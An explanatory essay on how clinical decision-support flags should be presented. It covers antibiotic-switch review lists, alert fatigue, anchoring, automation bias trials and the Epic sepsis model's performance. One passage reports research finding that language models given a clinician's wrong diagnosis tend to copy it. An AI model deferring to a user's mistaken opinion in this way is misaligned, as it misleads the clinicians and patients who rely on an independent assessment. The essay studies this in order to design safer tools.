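Mr Shah has an abscess, a pocket of pus, in his abdomen. Antibiotics penetrate pus poorly, so the drugs may be holding the infection in check without clearing it. An undrained abscess is on the decision aid's list of infections that may need special consideration, and the pharmacist has to look for a documented plan or ask a specialist. The scan report describes the abscess in free text. The plan isn't written down, but the surgeon plans to drain it tomorrow and told the ward sister so this morning. The pharmacist leaves Mr Shah on the drip and arranges another review for the day after the operation.

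The abscess is equivalent to the broken leg in Meehl's example, because it is easy to recognise once somebody looks and it changes the answer. The pharmacist can act on it without unusual judgement, but she needs to open the scan report and speak to the ward, so just glancing at the score would add nothing here.

The flag on Mr Shah isn't wasted either. If the pharmacist had found that nobody had booked the operation, the review might have helped him more than Mrs Ellis's helped her. The Welsh switching rounds had similar results. Of the 63 patients, the team switched 35% to oral treatment, stopped the prescription for 17%, and made some other change for 21%, such as a further test or a different drug. The remaining 27% weren't suitable for a switch.

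A programmer could add a rule for abscesses, and Bolton and colleagues suggest similar overriding rules for certain infections. But a diagnosis code may not show whether a surgeon has already drained the abscess, and specialists sometimes recommend an early switch for these infections. A note beside Mr Shah's name would be safer than taking him off the list, because a review might discover a forgotten operation.

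The researchers count both patients as successes if their vital signs stay normal until 9 pm, so any of the 4.4 correct names in the top five could be patients like Mr Shah. If 70% of stable patients were suitable for tablets (an invented figure), reviewing the top five would lead to about three switches, compared with one or two from reviewing five patients chosen at random.

### What a live test would have to measure

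Ross and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that they did not test it in live use. They knew of no machine-learning system for this switch that had been tested that way. However, Bolton's team has run a randomised study of such advice on written cases, and several hospitals have tried simpler rule-based alerts on real wards.

Past records can't show whether an early switch would have been safe. In one of the researchers' examples, a patient had five different antibiotics over about two weeks and never switched, although the score rose as the vital signs improved. The researchers take this as a sign that an earlier switch could have been safe. It may well have been, but the doctors may have had a reason not to switch that didn't show in the vital signs. In another example, the system favoured an earlier switch, but the patient became more unwell around the time of the actual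 switch. The forecasts use the recent past to predict the next 12 hours, so they are least reliable when a patient's condition changes suddenly.

A trial would also have to separate the effect of the list from that of the reviewers. Checking one patient against the criteria is already quick, as Ross and colleagues point out, so the list can help only by improving the choice of which patients specialists review. A hospital that introduced the list and hired another pharmacist to work through it would probably see more switches even if the names were in random order. A fair trial would compare two teams with the same staff, training and number of reviews a day, one using the ranked list and the other choosing patients as it does now.

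## How should a flag be presented so that the clinician still judges?

The London system's score for a patient could reach a clinician in different ways. A pharmacist might open a list at 9 am and see the patient in third place. Or a doctor might be prescribing something else when a window opens on her screen with an instruction to change the antibiotic and a request to justify any refusal. The doctor has more reason than the pharmacist to click through without thinking about the patient.

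### Interrupting the clinician or waiting

Most of the evidence on interruptions concerns medication alerts, the windows that open when a doctor prescribes a drug that may be unsafe for the patient. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see many irrelevant alerts stop reading them properly and miss the important ones.

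Many alerts are irrelevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* covers a system that produced 39,286 alerts in under a year. Reviewers looked at 382 of them and judged 28 clinically relevant, about one in 14. Those 382 were for drugs whose alerts doctors often override, so the relevant share of all alerts may be higher.

Clinicians can have good reasons to override an alert, so a high override rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. One of the most common reasons for overriding was that the patient had already tolerated the drug, which the rule behind the alert didn't check.

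Interruptions can also work. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where a model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. The trial covered 596 visits by patients with an estimated risk of at least 2%. In about half, a window prompted the clinician to consider assessing the patient. In the rest, only a line in the patient's summary panel showed that the risk was high. Clinicians decided to assess the patient in 42% of visits with the window and 4% of visits with only the summary line, and they documented an assessment in 22% and 4%. The year before, with neither display, they had documented one in 8% of visits by similar patients, so the summary line alone seems not to have increased assessments.

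The trial showed that the window changed what clinicians did, but not that it helped patients. The estimated risks averaged just over 3%, which implies about 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients, but none were recorded in either group. The model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics, although some attempts may have gone unrecorded. If most assessments find nothing, clinicians may respond less readily after a few years than they did during the six-month trial.

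A display that doesn't interrupt clinicians can still work. Patients were less likely to die on units that had one such display, the CONCERN icon, perhaps because its developers trained the staff and put it on a list that nurses and doctors look at all day.

A ranked review list also lets the hospital set the amount of work, which alerts don't. In the London test, more than 20 patients a day had stable vital signs. An alert for each would mean more than 20 interruptions, while a pharmacist with time for five reviews can do the top five on a list and stop. A poor model wastes some of those reviews but doesn't create more. The drawbacks are that somebody has to open the list and that patients further down wait. The Vanderbilt results are a reason to worry that the list will go unopened, although they involved a line beside one patient's name, which is easier to overlook than a list that is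 somebody's job.

An alert should interrupt clinicians only when waiting is dangerous. Hospital staff interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* wanted the degree of interruption to match how critical the problem is, and an AI tool in Kenyan clinics uses colours for a similar purpose. In the same interviews, administrators tended to call an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations, while clinicians cared whether it changed treatment. A hospital that uses only the administrators' criteria will have little reason to remove an alert that everybody dismisses.

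### Information or a recommendation

Software can describe a patient's situation to the clinician or advise on what to do. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two. The researchers asked 438 clinicians to read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man with a mental health emergency, and to send either medical help or the police. They varied the men's race and religion at random. Some clinicians saw the output of a language model that the researchers had deliberately biased to favour the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. The output was either a recommendation to call the police or a flag for risk of violence.

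Clinicians without any advice showed no clear bias. When clinicians saw the biased recommendations, the odds that they would call the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. With the biased flags, neither difference was clear (odds ratios of 1.12 and 0.79).

Flags also had less influence than recommendations when the model was unbiased. An unbiased model's recommendation to call the police multiplied the odds that a clinician would do so by 2.74, while its flag multiplied them by 1.57. For a clinician who would otherwise call the police 30% of the time, that means 54% after a recommendation and 40% after a flag. A hospital that uses flags therefore gives up some of the benefit when the model is right in order to limit the harm when it is wrong. Each group had only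 about 80 to 100 clinicians, and the margins of error for biased flags and biased recommendations overlap, so it is uncertain how much flags protect against a biased model.

When time is very short, a recommendation may be more useful. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, studied the treatment of badly injured children, where a team has minutes to decide on a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases, and 30 seconds after hearing each one to finish answering. In some cases, a display collected the findings as they came in. In others, the display also gave a recommendation at the end, which was wrong a quarter of the time.

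| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information only, compared with no support | 1.26 | 0.79–1.98 |
| Information and recommendation, compared with no support | 1.80 | 1.21–2.70 |
| Information and recommendation, compared with information only | 1.44 | 0.96–2.14 |

Only the second result is statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that recommendations beat information. Clinicians also settled many of their answers before the recommendation appeared, when the two displays were identical, yet 64% of these early answers were correct when a recommendation was to follow, compared with 55% when none was. Part of this gap arises because some clinicians later corrected wrong answers, which removed those answers from the early group. But chance may explain some of the apparent benefit of recommendations.

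Before their experiment, Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed nine emergency physicians, who wanted clear advice. One said that a label of "medium risk" would leave him wondering whether the treatment was recommended. The physicians also wanted room to disagree, but worried about the legal consequences of doing so if the hospital stored the recommendation in the patient's record. During the experiment, a trainee surgeon said she might be more afraid to go against the AI in real life, because she would assume that it had learned from the best standard.

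These wishes conflict less than they seem to. "Medium risk" is unhelpful largely because the reader doesn't know what to do with it, and a flag can fix that by naming the decision to consider. If the flag reads "Could this patient switch to tablets?", the pharmacist knows what to review and can answer no without going on record as defying the software.

A question also leaves value judgements to the clinician. *Owning Decisions* points out that any system that recommends an action presupposes such judgements, for example about how much risk of relapse is acceptable for an earlier discharge. Describing the patient avoids the most obvious of these judgements but still isn't neutral, because somebody has to choose the normal ranges for vital signs.

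### Who looks first

People tend to stay close to the first opinion they see, which psychologists call anchoring. One remedy is to make clinicians commit to a view before they see the software's output. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image. The other eight gave provisional answers first, then saw the AI's answers and could change their own.

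When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the number that differed from the AI's. Answering first took no extra time.

Whether the extra agreement was good depended on the AI. For findings on which radiologists usually agree, which makes the right answer fairly reliable, accuracy was as follows.

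| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answers shown from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Radiologist answers first | 94% | 66% |

Showing radiologists the AI's answers from the start raised their accuracy by two percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when it was wrong. If all mistakes are equally bad, these figures suggest that showing the answers from the start does more good than harm as long as the AI is wrong less than a third of the time. This AI was right about 94% of all findings, and the radiologists who saw its answers from the start were slightly more accurate overall (91% compared with 90%). With so few participants, any of these differences could be due to chance.

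A larger trial with language models gave a similar result. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 doctors work through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that set out where its assessment and the doctor's agreed and differed. Doctors scored 85% on average when they saw the AI's assessment first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using ordinary reference sources. The difference between the two orders could be chance, although doctors who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

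In this trial, asking the doctors first unexpectedly influenced the AI's list, which was supposed to be independent. After the doctors entered their own answers into the system, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this effect in simulations with 61 published cases and 21 versions of language models. When given the opinion of a clinician who had missed the right diagnosis, 14 of the 21 were significantly more likely to miss it too. Accuracy fell by 5.4 percentage points on average, and by nearly 30 for GPT-4o. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the lost accuracy in the three models the researchers tested this way.

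A hospital can avoid the problem more simply by having the model finish its assessment before it receives the clinician's, and by hiding the result until she has entered her own. Software that ranks patients by their vital signs doesn't receive the reviewer's opinion, so it can't copy it.

Doctors who commit to an answer first sometimes change it. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior specialists reconsidered difficult endocrinology cases after seeing an AI's diagnosis. When their first answer was wrong and differed from the AI's, they corrected it between 35% and 47% of the time. The diseases were rare, and the juniors had been right only about a third of the time, so they were probably less confident in their first answers than the radiologists were.

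In a third arrangement, the software shows its answer only when it differs from the clinician's. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, tested this with 50 pharmacists who checked whether pills matched a prescription. This arrangement saves attention, but pharmacists lost more trust when the software wrongly disagreed with a correct decision than when it showed the same mistake from the start. The extra loss was only about two points on a 100-point scale, though it could add up if most disagreements were the software's mistakes.

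The evidence doesn't favour either order strongly enough to justify imposing it everywhere. A review list can't fully hide the software's assessment, because a patient's place on the list reveals it. But the list can withhold the score until the reviewer has answered a question about something the software has no data on. This is worth doing even if it doesn't reduce anchoring, because it makes the reviewer check for that missing information.

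### Reasons the clinician can check

Developers often attach an explanation to a recommendation, such as a list of the inputs that influenced it most. Mastrianni and colleagues describe the research on these explanations as mixed. In some studies, explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice, and in others more likely. A wrong recommendation can come with a list of plausible factors as easily as a right one. Explanations also help only those who read them, and in work that the next section covers, clinicians opened them 9% of the time.

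An alternative is evaluative support, in which the software sets out the evidence for and against each option and doesn't choose between them. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice? (2025)* contrasts this with the usual approach, which it calls "recommend and defend". *Visual Evaluative AI (2024)* describes a tool of this kind for skin cancer, which shows how features of an image count for or against each possible diagnosis. It uses a measure called the weight of evidence, which in its standard form is

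log(P(finding if the diagnosis is right) ÷ P(finding if it is wrong))

Suppose 60% of infected wounds leak cloudy fluid, and so do 15% of uninfected ones (both figures are invented). Cloudy fluid multiplies the odds of infection by 0.6 ÷ 0.15 = 4, so its weight is log 4, which is positive. A finding that is more common in uninfected wounds has a negative weight and appears on the other side of the display. The weights can be added if the findings are independent, but often they aren't, as with the radiologists who counted the same shadow twice.

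*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework (2024)* reports an experiment in which showing people evidence for and against didn't improve their decisions. It made them slower, and many engaged with the evidence only superficially. The researchers call for tests in specific fields and with higher stakes, where people might put in more effort. Until such tests show a benefit, it seems wise to keep the evidence short and reserve it for reviews with time set aside.

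Clinicians tend to ask for more practical information. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of decisions about sepsis, clinicians were much more interested in AI support for discretionary decisions if it offered accurate evidence from past patients beyond the published literature.

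The most useful reason to show with a flag is often the patient's data over time. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes two patients with identical values at one moment, one recovering and the other getting worse. A prediction based on that moment alone would be the same for both, but a small chart of the past three days would let a clinician tell them apart at a glance.

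Uncertainty is harder to show well. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, pharmacists saw a histogram of 50 predictions the software had made for the same pill. The predictions agree when the histogram has a single tall bar rather than several scattered ones. Kim and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, showing uncertainty raised pharmacists' trust in the software, but that is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify the added trust.

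A histogram also can't show information the software never had. All 50 predictions could show a patient's vital signs staying normal while pus collects under his dressing. A flag should therefore list the relevant information the software didn't use. This recommendation rests more on reasoning than on trials. Clinicians would soon ignore a standard disclaimer, as they do other alerts. A note such as "Last wound note: Monday, 4 pm" is better because it is specific to the patient and gives the reviewer something to do.

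### Making disagreement easy and learning from it

Refusing a suggestion should take one step, just like accepting it. But a hospital also needs to know why clinicians disagree, and voluntary comments won't provide enough information. At Vanderbilt, clinicians left comments in only 7% of visits. A short menu of reasons is a reasonable compromise, as long as the reasons fit the decision. In several studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors could choose "other" without writing anything.

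Prompting clinicians when they disagree with the AI may also help. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, had 96 physicians diagnose ten written cases, see an AI's diagnosis and then revise their own if they wished. Those who got a reminder about responsibility whenever the two diagnoses differed were right 72% of the time, compared with 59% in the control group. Telling physicians at the start that they were fully responsible made no difference. Each group had only 24 physicians, and Liu and Wu note that such reminders might lose their effect as people tire of them.

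#### Overrides as training data

Most hospitals do no more than count overrides. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes using them to improve the software, and distinguishes five types of override that each need a different response.

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | She knows something that isn't in the data | The data the software receives |
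| Judgement | She has the same information but disagrees | The software's estimate of which action is best |
| Workflow | She agrees but has no time today | Nothing |
| Protocol | A local rule requires something else | The software's record of local rules |
| Capability | She lacks the skill or confidence to do it | Support for the clinician |

The first type corresponds to side information, and a review system needs to collect this type most. If pharmacists keep rejecting flags because of undrained abscesses, the hospital learns which part of the scan report to extract next.

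The fifth type is the most original part of the proposal. Suppose that 35 of 50 family doctors override a recommended heart failure drug because they aren't confident about starting it. Software that treats every override as a correction will conclude that the drug is a bad idea and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. Their solution is to give more weight to clinicians who are skilled at the task in question. In their model, the probability that a clinician prefers her own action to the recommended one is

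1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × D))

where D is how much better her action really is, and β is larger for more skilled clinicians. If D is 1, a clinician with β = 0.2 chooses the better action 55% of the time, hardly more than by chance, while one with β = 3 chooses it 95% of the time. An override by the second clinician is therefore much stronger evidence that the recommendation was wrong.

Singh and colleagues work for a company that uses such a system and have not yet published tests of the model's predictions. The method also requires the hospital to estimate each clinician's skill. Doctors who already worry about the legal effect of a recorded disagreement are unlikely to welcome these estimates and may stop giving honest reasons.

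The more basic objection is that clinicians can be wrong to override an alert. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts by the primary care clinicians who overrode them most often. About 68% were appropriate, but the rest exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. In Poly and colleagues' review, all five studies that assessed harm found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

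Even skilled clinicians can share a bad habit, and software that learns from their overrides can copy it, as can a model trained on past prescriptions. A hospital should check what happened to the patients, or ask a second specialist to review a sample, before it lets overrides change the ranking. Overrides in which clinicians report missing information are safer to act on, because the hospital can add the information and leave the rest of the model alone.

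### One alert rewritten

Mr Hale, an invented patient, has an infected surgical wound after a bowel operation. It is Wednesday, his fourth day of intravenous antibiotics, and his vital signs have settled. The left column of the table shows a poor alert about him, and the middle column shows a flag to replace it. The flag highlights abnormal values, shows changes over time and keeps the display concise, following the guidelines that Mastrianni and colleagues drew from their interviews.

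| Poor alert | Better flag | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| A window opens whenever a doctor opens his chart | He is third of five on the infection pharmacist's 9 am list | A switch can wait a few hours |
| "Switch to oral antibiotics" | "Could Mr Hale switch to tablets?" | It names the decision without making it |
| "Key factors: temperature, heart rate" | "Temperature on the past three mornings: 38.6, 37.9, 37.2 °C" | The pharmacist can check the trend |
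| No evidence against | "White cell count up since yesterday, from 9.8 to 12.1" | One abnormal result points the other way |
| No mention of missing data | "Not used: wound findings, notes, scans. Last wound note: Monday, 4 pm" | It shows where to look |
| No question | "How is the wound today? Better, same, worse, not checked" | Somebody has to look at the wound |
| "AI confidence: 82%" | After she answers: "Chance that all five vital signs stay in range until 9 pm: 82%" | The number says nothing about the wound |
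| "Accept" takes one click, and "Override" needs a typed explanation | "Suggest tablets", "Keep the drip" and "Other change" take one click each, with a short menu of reasons | Disagreeing is as easy as agreeing |

The new flag is longer than the alert, but this is acceptable because the pharmacist reads five a day, during time set aside for them. If a window with the same text interrupted a doctor 20 times a day, it would be worse than the original alert.

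The question about the wound matters most. The pharmacist can't answer it from her desk, so she asks the nurse to take off the dressing, and they find the redness has spread well beyond the line drawn around it on Monday. She records "worse" and keeps Mr Hale on the drip. That answer should also trigger an immediate message to the surgical team, because a spreading infection is a good reason to interrupt someone.

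## Do clinicians notice when the system is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume that no alert means no problem, despite available evidence to the contrary. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, the clinician acts on wrong advice, for example by switching a patient to tablets while his wound infection is spreading. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because the system raised no flag. Most experiments concern commission errors, probably because they are easier to set up. But a pharmacist who works through a review list examines only the patients on it, so omission errors may well be the bigger problem for software that flags patients.

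### Acting on wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to give each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each image, which they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

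| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Nobody read the mammograms without advice, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure how much wrong advice lowered accuracy. The researchers acknowledged this, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly without advice (an invented figure), right advice raised their accuracy by 15 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 45.

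The researchers also chose the error rate, which was 30% in the 40 later cases. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that this rate is far higher than in systems clinicians use in practice, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. With fewer errors, the total harm would be smaller. If accuracy is 60 points lower whenever the advice is wrong, a system that is wrong 30% of the time lowers overall accuracy by 18 points, and one that is wrong 2% of the time lowers it by 1.2. But the harm from each error could be larger, because radiologists who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one.

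A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience seems to have protected these readers better than it did the radiologists in the mammography study, though 30 readings per group is not many.

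#### Flawed advice from language models

The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

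Physicians with the flawed recommendations averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others averaged 85%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Physicians can clearly still be misled after a 20-hour course. As Sánchez notes, though, the trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. It also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that a model with this many errors is worse than no model.

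Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in a trial with a similar design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

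This is encouraging, but planted errors are probably easier for a checking model to spot than real ones, because the checking models had no part in making them. Real errors may come from gaps that many models share, and the light could then be green when the advice is wrong. A physician who had learned to rely on the light would then be worse off than one who had never seen it.

### Ignoring or improving wrong advice

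Clinicians sometimes do much better. In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (Bolton, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 42 clinicians from 23 British hospitals read 12 written cases of patients on intravenous antibiotics and judged whether each patient could switch to oral treatment. They always had the patient's data and the national decision aid. In some cases they also saw two recommendations, one from the researchers' AI model and one from a program that applied the guidelines.

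In the trial reported in *AI Support Shifts Antibiotic Switching Decisions*, clinicians could recognise and ignore wrong advice from the AI, and most decisions were similar with and without its recommendations. The AI's explanations had little to do with this, because clinicians opened them only 9% of the time. Those who did open one spent about a quarter of their time on the case reading it.

When the recommendations did change decisions, they mainly moved clinicians towards not switching. In the clearest example, the AI and the guideline program both advised against a switch. Most clinicians who didn't see the recommendations chose to switch the patient, while most who saw them chose not to. This counted as an improvement because the patient's real doctors had not switched either. But real doctors often switch late, so the advice may have reinforced the delay that such software should reduce.

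Half the participants disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions, although as a group they had become less likely to switch patients. *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025), from CAMO-Net, the research network behind the trial, links this change to a culture of caution among prescribers. It goes too far in also presenting the results as a challenge to the worry about over-reliance. The clinicians resisted some wrong advice, but advice to be careful changed their decisions without many of them noticing.

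In a larger experiment, physicians made better choices than the AI recommended. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose fluids and drugs to support blood pressure in difficult sepsis cases. Five experts had already rated every option. Physicians without AI advice chose an optimal treatment 47% of the time. Always following the AI's single recommendation would have led to an optimal treatment 32% of the time, but physicians who saw it chose one 56% of the time. The poor advice did no visible harm, though the difference between 47% and 56% could be due to chance.

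Physicians who had the AI's advice chose the recommended plan more often than unaided physicians did (27% compared with 8%), with no clear difference between good and bad recommendations, as automation bias would predict. But when the recommendation was poor, many chose a plan close to it, such as the same drug with a little less fluid. These similar plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. A few physicians wrote that the advice made them reconsider the case, and one felt that somebody was judging the decision.

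Adjusting a recommendation works only if the right answer is close to it, as it can be with a wrong dose but usually isn't with a wrong diagnosis. Less prescriptive advice did not solve the problem either. Another group, shown only a list of treatments to avoid, chose the optimal treatment 43% of the time. When the list wrongly warned against a good treatment, they chose a listed treatment 4% of the time, compared with 16% for unaided physicians.

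#### What could explain the difference

Whether clinicians notice an error probably depends most on how easily they can check the advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. A clinician deciding about antibiotics can compare the recommendation with a temperature chart and a list of criteria, but a radiologist choosing between two BI-RADS categories has only the image and her own impression of it. In the antibiotic trial, the guideline program may also have contradicted the AI in some of the cases where the AI was wrong, which would have worked as a warning.

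The participants also differed. A third of those in the antibiotic trial specialised in infectious diseases, and the researchers recruited through personal contacts and a professional association's mailing list. These participants probably knew more about the decision than the average ward doctor. The trial could also have missed a moderate effect, because it included only 42 clinicians and only some of the 12 recommendations were wrong.

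Some of the problem is not specific to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers, who check the first reader's opinion of a mammogram, were better at overturning an AI's mistakes than a human's. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after a wrong AI opinion as after a wrong human one. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (81% compared with 85%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

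Average accuracy can also hide where the mistakes are. On past records, the AI in the sepsis experiment did better overall than the doctors who had treated the patients. That advantage disappeared for patients who had abnormal results in several organ systems, and for those who could reasonably have been treated in widely different ways. Clinicians would most want help with these patients, but would also have the most trouble judging whether the help is good.

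### Patients whom the system does not flag

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied omission errors with a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI had failed to mark a cancer in 14 of the mammograms. The median reader found 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second when the AI had missed the cancer.

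Part of the drop may have occurred because readers became less willing to recall women the second time. That would lead them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. They did miss more cancers, and on the 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, they raised fewer false alarms with the AI than without it (specificity rose from 21% to 39%). All ten read without the AI first, so the study can't rule out this explanation. The test set also contained far more AI mistakes than a clinic would see.

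According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers suggest that makers of such products focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. But the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

#### A fixed number of reviews

The readers in this study at least looked at every image. With a review list, nobody may open the chart of a patient near the bottom. Suppose that 60 patients are on intravenous antibiotics, 24 of them could switch to tablets, and a pharmacist has time for 12 reviews a day. The top 12 names on the list include nine suitable patients, and the top nine include seven. (All these figures are invented.)

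| How the pharmacist chooses 12 patients | Suitable patients found | Chance that a given low-ranked patient gets a review that day |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.8 | 20% |
| The top 12 on the list | 9 | 0% |
| The top 9, plus 3 at random from the other 51 | 8 | 6% |

The list nearly doubles the number of suitable patients the pharmacist finds, with no extra work, but it takes reviews away from everyone else. If she worked through the ward in turn, she would reach every patient within five days. With the list, a suitable patient ranked 40th gets no review today, and none tomorrow if the patient's data look much the same. A hospital that counts only the pharmacist's switches will consider the list a clear success because it won't see the patients she missed.

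#### Sparse records

Patients with little data are especially likely to be overlooked. Ross and colleagues' system needs a minimum number of readings, so a patient who has just arrived from another hospital may not be on the list.

Patients with few readings above that minimum can also lose out, because the system's forecasts for them are likely to be less certain. For example, if a patient's predicted heart rate is 82, doubling the standard deviation from 5 to 10 cuts the chance of staying below the limit of 90 from about 95% to 79%. If the other chances that make up her score dropped similarly, she could fall a long way down the list because nobody measured her often enough. A system that looked for patients at risk of getting worse would be safer, because the same uncertainty would move her up.

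Other models tend to predict something close to the average risk when they have little information about a patient, and for a rare condition such as sepsis the average is low. A patient whom nobody has tested can therefore look safe.

The record can also be thinner for some groups than for others. Sánchez describes Obermeyer and colleagues' audit of a commercial program that chose patients for extra care, using past healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program selected too few Black patients, and clinicians who saw only the selected patients had no way to notice. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

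#### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model before anyone outside the company had evaluated it, according to Sánchez. In 2021, researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model had an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a precision of 12%.

These rates imply that about 66 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model flagged about 22 of them and missed 44, and it also flagged roughly 160 patients without sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that clinicians would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

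Staff must have noticed the false alarms. The missed cases were much harder to notice, because a patient whose sepsis the model missed looks like any other patient whose sepsis was diagnosed late. Each clinician also sees only a few such patients, so it would take a count across the whole hospital to show that the model was missing two thirds of sepsis cases.

Later tests of the first version gave similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies of more than 900,000 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

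Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version gave its inputs the same weights at every hospital, while the second is a set of boosted trees that each hospital trains on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. TechTarget reports that Epic cites this result in reply to the meta-analysis.

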